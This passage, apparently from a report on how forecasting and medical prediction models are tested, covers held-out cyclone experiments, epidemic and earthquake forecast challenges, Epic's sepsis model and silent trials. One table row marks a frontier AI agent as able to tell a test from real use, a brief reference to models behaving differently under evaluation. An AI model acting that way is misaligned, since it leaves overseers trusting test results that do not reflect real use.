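Developers can test how a model handles unprecedented storms, without waiting for one, by leaving strong storms out of its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an early learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This cut the data by a quarter and took out roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

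They then tested each version on 20 storms of about Category 5 strength, with pressures below 970 hPa. The versions trained on strong storms forecast these fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms produced forecasts that barely went below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm that had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, it forecast that the storm would weaken, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

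The model forecast global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the others, and it got the tracks of the strong storms about right. A service that relied on these ordinary scores would have had no reason to reject it. This is direct evidence against the strong claim's second premise, that a good record is a reliable guide to future cases. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) similarly holds that testing on withheld data is not enough, because a model must also work in unfamiliar conditions.

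In a more encouraging experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. The model could still forecast some strong storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the fully trained version. A local record may therefore resemble weather from elsewhere in a model's training data. For example, a temperature that London has never reached can be ordinary in Madrid. This may partly explain why the newer models coped with record heat.

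The experiment covers one model, and its 5,100 forecasts come from only 20 storms. Newer models are much better at cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN still underestimated peak winds, and nobody had removed strong storms from its training data, so it is still unknown whether it could forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on.

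### Seasonal forecasts and climate projections

Daily forecasts are easy to check largely because there are so many of them. A seasonal forecast, such as whether next winter will be milder than usual, uses much of the same science and instruments, but each region has only one winter a year. Siegert's study of European summer temperatures covered 27 summers. A system with no serious failures in 27 independent seasons could still have a failure rate of about 10%. The seasons are also not fully independent, because slow changes in the ocean can affect several in a row.

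A learned model needs most of the past years for training, which leaves few for testing. There are also early signs that learned seasonal models perform poorly outside the range of their training data. Zhang and colleagues cite one that struggled with extreme values of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters.

Climate projections are harder to check. Nobody can score a projection for 2050 until 2050, and even then only if greenhouse gas emissions have followed the assumed path. Sun and colleagues point out that testing whether a learned climate model gets the frequency of the rarest storms right would take at least hundreds of years of data. Reliable global records don't go back that far, so a physics-based model would have to supply the data used as ground truth.

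Scientists can defend a physics-based climate projection without waiting for 2050, because they can check the model against physical laws, the recent past and evidence of ancient climates. The strong claim does not rely on this kind of understanding, so it is weakest where outcomes are scarce.

### Is the ground truth really independent?

A sceptic could object that even daily weather lacks an independent ground truth, because the analysis used to score forecasts comes partly from a physics-based model. Biegert and colleagues accept that this arguably gives the physics-based model a slight advantage in their comparison.

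The choice of analysis matters a great deal for extremes. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's operational analysis with ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather. For 2022, the operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records over land and ERA5 contained 622,799. Only 317,268 appeared in both, fewer than three in ten of all the records found in either, although many of the others were close together in place and time. Each learned model had picked up the quirks of the data it trained on, so its score depended on which analysis was used. Against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their lead and came out behind the physics-based ensemble on some measures. An older learned model, trained only on ERA5, did worst against the operational analysis but beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5.

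A model that closely matches an analysis can also reproduce its errors. Chalumeau and colleagues note that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model that matched it perfectly would still underestimate the strongest winds in hurricanes.

Meteorologists can check forecasts directly against instrument readings. Wessel and colleagues did so with 5,778 weather stations, and the learned models again came out ahead. WeatherNext 2 had a skill of 0.10 for records three days ahead and 0.19 at three and a half days, a smaller lead than the operational analysis had suggested. The analyses use these stations too, but a thermometer reading does not depend on anyone's model. Even a constructed ground truth can be good enough to expose a bad forecast, because for large-scale weather several days ahead, the errors in the analysis are small compared with those in the forecast.

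This reply works less well in poor regions. Weather stations are dense in Europe but sparse across much of Africa. Where observations are missing, the analysis relies more on the model's own short forecast, so the score may look best where it is least reliable. People in these places often have few other sources of warning.

### How do other systems compare?

The table rates two kinds of forecast and four other systems against the eight conditions. The marks for daily weather apply to ordinary conditions in a well-observed region. The sepsis alert is software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cancer screening system looks for tumours in breast X-rays. The flight-control function is software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. The frontier AI agent writes and runs software for a company.

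Doctors can confirm a suspected cancer within weeks, but one that the system missed may go undetected for years. Staff who see a sepsis alert may also make the diagnosis that later decides whether the alert was right. A flight-control function is designed to change what the aircraft does next. Some of an AI agent's mistakes are slow to surface, and how much harm they do depends on what the company lets the agent access.

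Counting the marks would be misleading because one unmet condition can outweigh several met ones. The flight-control function meets five of the eight conditions, but a single error could kill everyone on board.

| Condition | Daily weather | Seasonal forecast | Sepsis alert | Cancer screening | Flight-control function | Frontier AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome arrives within days | Met | Unmet | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
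| Outcome observed for nearly every case | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
| Measurement largely independent | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Outcome does not react to the output | Met | Met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Cases many and varied | Met | Unmet | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Good baseline exists | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met |
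| Single error usually survivable | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met |
| System cannot tell a test from real use | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Unmet |

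## Has the practice worked for epidemics and earthquakes?

Epidemiologists and seismologists now publicly score forecasts made in advance, although their fields meet fewer of the eight conditions than daily weather forecasting does. Epidemic forecasters learn the outcome within weeks, but the counts are unreliable and people change their behaviour. Earthquakes are recorded accurately, but forecasters may wait years for a handful of large ones.

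### How the flu and COVID-19 challenges work

In the early 2010s, researchers in the United States had many models for forecasting flu. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, most published their results months or years after the fact, and they forecast different quantities and scored their forecasts differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, therefore launched a forecasting challenge for the 2013–14 season. The challenge, now called FluSight, has run every season since except 2020–21.

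Universities, companies and other teams can enter FluSight. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for those two seasons. Each week, teams forecast, one to four weeks ahead, how many patients hospitals would admit with laboratory-confirmed flu, both nationally and in each state. They gave a range of possible numbers with probabilities attached. CDC combined the entries into an ensemble by taking the median, and later scored the entries and the ensemble against the hospitals' reports. For 2022–23 it used the reports as they stood on 13 June 2023, three days after the end of the last week that teams had forecast.

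In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Two years later, its public archive held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The Hub told teams in advance that it would score their forecasts of deaths against counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University.

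Both projects use the weighted interval score, a proper scoring rule that adds the width of a forecast's intervals to a penalty for missing. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% interval of 40 to 60 admissions. If hospitals admit 50 patients, the score for that interval is its width, 20. If they admit 30, the score also includes four times the distance by which the interval missed, for a total of 60. For a 95% interval the multiplier is 40, so false confidence is penalized heavily. The full score is a weighted sum over several intervals. The baseline forecast is last week's count, with a margin based on past weekly changes.

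### Ensembles did well, except when it mattered most

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 79 weeks of death forecasts. Of the 26 models that teams submitted regularly enough to compare, 17 beat the baseline. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and the best individual model had 37% less. For any given state and week, the ensemble was less likely than any other model to have the best forecast. But it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. An agency has to choose a forecast before it knows which model will be right, so consistency matters more to it than occasionally having the best forecast.

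The flu ensemble also beat its baseline every season. The figures below for 2023–24 and 2024–25 come from *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) and leave out the first weeks of each season.

| Ensemble forecasts of | Period | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | April 2020 to October 2021 | 0.61 | 90% |
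| Flu admissions | 2021–22 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Flu admissions | 2022–23 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Flu admissions | 2023–24 | 0.74 | 92% |
| Flu admissions | 2024–25 | 0.60 | 91% |

*State-level forecasts, up to about four weeks ahead*

Part of the apparent yearly improvement in flu forecasting comes from the baseline used for comparison, a forecast of no change. That baseline did badly in the 2024–25 season, which had several peaks and rapid changes. Between the last two seasons, the ensemble's average error rose from 43 to 75, but its skill relative to the baseline improved because the baseline's error rose more, from 57 to 125.

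Cramer and colleagues found that forecasts of deaths had about 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead had roughly three to four times as much error at that range as at one week. Yet 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks and only 11 at one week, because the baseline assumes no change and its error grew even faster.

Forecasts were least reliable when an epidemic was changing quickly. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. At the worst point of the steep rise in flu in November 2022, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of places. Mathis and colleagues mention just one entry whose intervals contained the outcome in more than 80% of places throughout that rise and peak. Its name, "humanjudgment", suggests that people made the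 forecasts. It did not submit enough forecasts for the full evaluation, and very wide intervals could produce the same result, so the finding is worth following up but is only weak evidence for human judgment.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases did much worse than forecasts of deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases by some weeks, so forecasters can use a rise in cases to predict a rise in deaths. The usual public health data contain no similar early sign of a rise in cases.

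CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because of these scores. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every lead time. Scoring gave CDC grounds to withdraw the forecasts, which is a large part of what a qualification process is for, even though it had not made them good. But CDC was slow to withdraw them. It kept posting for 13 months after November 2020, when the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead.

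### Learned models in the same contest

Learned models enter these challenges on the same terms as other entries. Influpaint, from the University of North Carolina, forecasts flu with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that Influpaint came ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and 24th of 27 the next season, then ranked among the top models in 2024–25. Its developers changed it during this period, so the three results describe different versions, as does the record of AIFS before its launch.

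Good results are easier to get on past data than in real-time forecasting. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025), an AI system wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions, and 14 of the resulting strategies beat the official ensemble in a retrospective test. The test covered 624 combinations of date, lead time and place, but these came from only three forecast dates, so the effective sample was far smaller.

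Retrospective tests can also leak information. Health agencies correct their counts for weeks after first publishing them, so a model tested later may receive corrected figures that a live forecaster would not have had. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) addresses this problem. Live scoring avoids it because forecasts are made before the corrections exist.

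### Is epidemic forecasting messier than weather forecasting?

Weather models deal with a physical system that satellites and weather stations observe, while epidemic models depend on how people interact and on sources such as clinic reports and internet data. Moran and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting* that such differences, including human behaviour, make disease harder to forecast. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub has since produced much evidence on both the data and the behaviour.

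Late reports can make a growing epidemic seem to have peaked. Suppose hospitals admit 100, 110 and then 121 patients in successive weeks, but report only 85% of the latest admissions to the agency on time. The agency then sees 100, 110 and 103.

Revisions to the reported counts affected the scoring surprisingly little. Lopez and colleagues excluded every week whose case count had later changed, and their results were essentially the same. The rankings for deaths were also robust to revised observations. Revisions mostly make forecasting harder rather than distort the comparison between models, because forecasters have to start from the first count but scorers can wait for the corrections.

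Waiting does not help when the meaning of the count changes. The definition of a COVID-19 case varied between states and over time, and official figures missed more infections because of home testing. Changes in reporting practice produced negative weekly death counts, and the Hub declined to score forecasts against them on 11 occasions. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) extends the approach to estimating the share of each virus variant, where the method for assigning samples to variants also changes during the evaluation.

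The data needed to score forecasts can also become unavailable. The requirement for US hospitals to report flu admissions was paused on 1 May 2024, so Frutos and colleagues could not score forecasts for the weeks after that date. Temperature records do not usually depend on a rule requiring thousands of institutions to report.

Epidemics are also hard to forecast because people change their behaviour in response, staying at home and later tiring of it. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021) point out in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* that public data do not record important aspects of this behaviour, such as whether people comply with official advice. Only seven of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

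*A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* observes that people may also respond to the forecast. If a forecast of full hospitals keeps people at home, it may score badly because it helped prevent what it predicted. The Hub's scores can't separate that effect from ordinary error.

### Earthquake forecasts lodged in advance

Seismologists face both of these problems to a lesser degree. Instruments record the time, location and strength of each earthquake, and a forecast does not affect the fault. But large earthquakes are rare, and modellers all know the same short history. A modeller who keeps adjusting a model until it matches that history can easily end up with one that cannot predict future earthquakes.

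Their remedy is to submit forecasts before the earthquakes happen. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) describes the first large experiment, which covered California for five years from 1 January 2006. The organisers specified the data source, the processing and the proposed scores at the start. Modellers submitted 17 forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) states that testing forecasts on later data "effectively eliminates concerns about overfitting".

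The experiment grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs testing centres in several countries. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that when the Collaboratory began an Italian experiment in August 2009, modellers submitted 18 forecasts to a centre at ETH Zurich. For some experiments, modellers submit their code and the centre runs it, so they can't adjust a forecast after seeing the first results.

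A forecast divides the region into many small boxes of space and magnitude and gives an expected number of earthquakes, *λ*, for each. If *n* earthquakes then occur in a box, and they occur independently, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that outcome is

*n* log *λ* − *λ* − log *n*!

The scorer adds this up over all the boxes. Almost every box stays empty and contributes −*λ*, a small penalty for expecting earthquakes that never came. A box with one earthquake contributes log *λ* − *λ*, which is a large negative number if the forecast had nearly ruled out an earthquake there. Some tests check whether the earthquakes that happened are compatible with a forecast, and others check which of two forecasts gave them the higher probability.

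### What 31 earthquakes could settle

Sachs et al. (2012) compared five of the forecasts using a method developed for tornado forecasts. They report that California had 31 earthquakes of the target size in the five years, which is too few to rule out many forecasts. If earthquakes were independent, 31 would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any forecast total from about 22 to 43, so one modeller could expect nearly twice as many earthquakes as another and both would pass. Of 13 forecasts that excluded aftershocks, ten passed every compatibility test.

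Comparing forecasts with each other worked better. The Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) reports that the best forecast smoothed the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or above since 1981 into a map. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) also call it the most informative model of the experiment. Including small earthquakes helped because there are roughly a thousand of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 5, which gave the modellers plenty of data on where the crust is active.

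Smaller differences would have gone undetected. If the logarithm of the ratio between two forecasts' probabilities has a standard deviation of 1 across earthquakes, its average over 31 independent earthquakes is uncertain by about 0.37 either way. One forecast would then have to give the earthquakes about 1.4 times its rival's probability, on average, before the difference was detectable. Aftershocks raise the real threshold because they are not independent of the earthquake that triggered them.

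The experiment could provide almost no evidence about the most destructive earthquakes. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, so 31 of magnitude 4.95 or above imply about three of 5.95 or above, and 0.3 of 6.95 or above. It would take around 500 years to record 31 earthquakes of magnitude 6.95 or above in California. A forecast can therefore have a good record on moderate earthquakes while its estimates for large ones depend on the assumption that they follow the same pattern.

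Longer experiments collect more earthquakes, but their results come later. The Italian organisers discussed this trade-off before any results came in, and a ten-year forecast submitted in 2009 could not receive its final score until 2019. Statisticians are still trying to learn more from the same data. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) proposes more procedures for comparing forecasts when almost all the observed counts are zero.

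### Which habits survived the move?

Epidemic forecasters kept almost all of the weather forecasting routine, including the weekly comparison of rival models on live data. CDC also uses this comparison to decide on upgrades. Frutos and colleagues compared the current flu ensemble, a simple median, with six versions that give more weight to models with good recent scores. In each of three seasons at least one of the six did better than the median, but the best version changed between seasons. They suggest keeping the median until one version consistently does best. ECMWF makes the same kind of decision about a new model, but has far more forecasts to base it on.

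The weak claim therefore held for epidemics despite noisy counts and human reactions. But these problems weakened the strong claim, because a model's record over many ordinary weeks was a poor guide to its performance in the next surge.

Earthquake forecasters use fixed rules and scoring, as weather forecasters do, but they can't correct their methods as quickly because too few earthquakes occur. Better instruments wouldn't speed this up, since the measurements are already good. A five-year round of testing can discredit a bad idea or identify a clear winner, but it can't support the regular upgrades that a weather service makes.

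Epidemic and earthquake forecasting also rely on a scorer who holds the forecasts before the outcome is known. This matters less in daily weather forecasting, where a model produces so many forecasts that a few lucky or doctored ones hardly affect its record. With 31 earthquakes or a few epidemic waves, a few such forecasts could decide the result.

The scorer need not be a complete outsider if the forecasts are public. Anyone can download the Hub's archive and repeat the scoring, so readers can check the Hub's own evaluation of death forecasts, even though many of its co-authors belong to the competing teams and might seem to be marking their own work. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) separately assessed 22 models and three ensembles in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, using a method designed for testing expert opinion.

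## What can medicine take from routine scoring and parallel running?

Epidemic forecasters submit their forecasts to a public scorer every week. Hospitals have no equivalent for the models that flag sick patients, so hundreds of hospitals can adopt a model before anyone except its developer has measured how well it works.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that used those records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

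Medical researchers usually summarise such a model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found 0.63. They had gone back over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. With alerts set to sound at a score of 6 or more, their counts give this table:

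| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert on 18% of all stays. It did better than chance, since the same number of alerts placed at random would have caught about 463 cases, or 18%, and the model caught 33%. But it scores 0.16 on Peirce's measure, compared with 0.52 for Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts.

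Doctors had also already recognised most of the 843 cases. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in good time, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the evaluation, gave two reasons why Epic's own figure was so much higher. Epic had counted a patient as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing practice varies. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already made the diagnosis. When another group, Kamran and colleagues, counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

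Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. That seems generous, given that a hospital buys an alert to learn something its doctors don't yet know. But the disagreement does show what was missing, which is a ground truth independent of the information used to make the prediction. Epic's ground truth was partly a record of what doctors had done, so it didn't meet that condition.

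Routine public scoring could have exposed the problem much sooner than the evaluation, which appeared three years after the model's release. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month, enough to estimate the AUC to within roughly 0.04 and so distinguish 0.63 from 0.76 with one month of data. But scoring against Epic's definition would have repeated Epic's mistake. Hospitals would first have needed to agree on an outcome, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did when it told teams in advance which death counts it would use.

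### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. The new model is clearly better, and Epic's own figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) were about right.

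The sepsis model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. A hospital that wanted to act only on sepsis due within 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. At Michigan the model also gave no reliable score before onset for 30% of septic patients, because the laboratory had not yet returned a blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded those patients, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to catching about 42% of all septic patients.

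Hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, Epic counted 95 organisations on the new version and more than 100 still on the old one. A score helps patients only if somebody has a duty to act on it. CDC acted when it withdrew its COVID-19 case forecasts, but no organisation has that role for sepsis models.

### How a silent trial works

Hospitals can find such problems before a model affects anyone by running a silent trial, medicine's form of parallel running. *STEP* (2026), which describes a system for running such trials in pathology laboratories, stresses that the model must be frozen and must run where the hospital means to use it. The steps are simple:

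1. The team freezes the model and connects it to the hospital's live data.
2. The model produces an output for each new patient, and the team stores it where the treating clinicians can't see it.
3. The clinicians treat their patients as usual.
4. Once the outcomes are in, the team scores the stored outputs and works out how many alerts staff would have received.
5. The hospital switches the model on, corrects it and repeats the trial, or drops it.

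A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found a failure at the fourth step that earlier testing had missed. Its model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report an AUC of 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of the original images. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, the model classed every kidney as obstructed, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

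The team first suspected a medical cause. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the image format. The model had trained on JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, and the new images were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

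Those patients could no longer provide a fair test because the team had used them to find the fault. After retraining the model, the team ran a second silent trial on 202 new patients, where the AUC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but wrongly flagged nearly half of the others.

No test on the original images could have found this fault, since they all came in the same format. ECMWF also caught a similar problem before the switch, when its learned models did worse with the upgraded analysis. In both cases the scores showed a fault, but people had to work out the cause from what they knew of the data.

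In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the sepsis alerts, so the alerts can't affect the outcomes used to score them. Hospitals can easily lose the chance to run such a trial once they use the alerts in care. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts and could not turn them off. A weather service never has to choose between using a forecast and testing it, because it can keep scoring the forecast after publishing it.

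Good results in a silent trial do not establish that patients would benefit, because clinicians might ignore the alerts or respond badly to them. Only a trial that lets clinicians respond, preferably with patients assigned at random, can show whether patients benefit.

### What silent trials have measured

Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues searched for every silent trial of medical AI published between 2015 and 2025. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) reports their results. Of 891 articles, 75 qualified, and these covered 16 countries. Seventy-five is a small number for a decade in which hundreds of hospitals adopted a single sepsis model.

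Almost all the trials reported the AUC or similar measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The trials reported even less about how staff would use the output or what patients thought of it. The lack of checks against clinicians' findings is the most serious omission, because an AUC is only as reliable as the outcome data used to calculate it, as Epic's first model showed.

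The published trials probably also make models look more successful than they are. Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist at Adelaide who previously worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial "the algorithm graveyard" in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. If many models fail at that stage, few of the failures are published in journals. The US National Hurricane Center, by contrast, publishes its errors every year, whether or not they reflect well on it.

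McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international group that wants to write agreed standards for silent trials, which currently have no formal guidelines. McCradden, London and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025) that hospitals could use the trials for much more than measuring accuracy, such as choosing an alert threshold, looking for differences between groups of patients, and seeing whether the model fits into the working day. The group also wants to cover law, cost and environmental effects, under the name "translational trial". McCradden would eventually like silent trials to be compulsory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

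There is a strong case for making these trials compulsory where outcomes are known quickly, as with sepsis. But a small hospital that has to assess a model's environmental effects as well as its accuracy may do both superficially, and the review suggests that many trials don't yet do the basic comparison with outcomes properly. A short compulsory core (a frozen model, an outcome defined beforehand and a published result) would be easier to enforce than the wider agenda.

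### Why a good result at one hospital may not hold at another

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why hospitals can't avoid this work by relying on somebody else's trial.

Patients differ between hospitals. When researchers tested one model of COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its AUC averaged 0.77. For a new group, the results implied an AUC between 0.63 and 0.87, and between a quarter and nearly twice as many deaths as the model predicted. A hospital considering the model would therefore have learned very little from the average about how well it would work there.

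Measurements differ too, and a learned model can pick up the differences instead of the disease. One model appeared to recognise hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78. Researchers then compared patients with and without fractures, matched on age, sex and similar traits, and on hospital process, including the type of scanner and the urgency of the request. The AUC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently learned much about which patients get which scanner, which would be useless in a hospital that arranged its scanning differently.

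Thirdly, patients and treatments change over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so anyone who monitored only AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

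Calibration matters because doctors often act when a predicted risk passes a fixed level. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the better calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which had the slightly higher AUC, would select 206.

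Epic's second model varied between sites in this way. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. The AUC was also lower at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

A weather centre largely avoids these problems. ECMWF's model makes one forecast for the whole globe from one analysis, which ECMWF prepares itself, and the centre can score that forecast everywhere at once. A persistent fault over a field in the Fens appears in the same record as good forecasts for Japan. The record therefore covers nearly every place where people will use the model, though less well where observations are sparse. A hospital's record covers only that hospital, and each hospital collects data in its own way, so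 a medical model in effect has a different analysis at every site.

Hospitals could get closer to the position of weather services by scoring the same model in the same way and publishing the results together. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model did roughly this. They used a common definition of sepsis, ran the analysis separately and pooled the results without sharing patient data. If a hundred hospitals did this permanently, a hospital new to the model could see how it performs at similar hospitals.

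Local training complicates this, because hospitals that train Epic's second model on their own patients' data run somewhat different models. Their results would be evidence about Epic's method of building models, but each hospital would still have to test its own model.

### What counts as a case?

All these scores depend on knowing who had the disease. The definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, although these are the cases that matter most to a hospital buying an alert. If the model flagged such a patient, the alert would be scored as a false alarm, and if it didn't, the miss would be scored as correct.

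The choice of definition makes a large difference even among patients whom doctors did treat. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in New England. They scored the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three official definitions:

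| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A developer who could choose among these could report anything from 0.85 to 0.94 without changing the model. The choice of patients matters as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were plainly not septic. Including these easy cases raises the score, much as including forecasts of dry weather in the Sahara would raise a weather forecaster's score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

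Experts reading the same image may not agree either. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report that seven radiologists looking for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays were unanimous on only 52. The set probably held more difficult cases than usual, because a learned model had labelled half of the 100 as pneumonia, but radiologists' readings still differ far more than those of thermometers.

### Cancers that surface years later

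Scoring is delayed in breast screening because a tumour that the readers miss may not be found for years. Scoring a model only on the women whose suspicious mammograms led to further tests would make the model appear never to miss a tumour.

Researchers fill the gap by waiting for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. The best evidence on how AI affects them comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists.

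Some results came quickly. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, could already compare the cancers found at screening. The comparison of missed cancers had to wait until January 2026, when Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published it with their colleagues. The main figures are:

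| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

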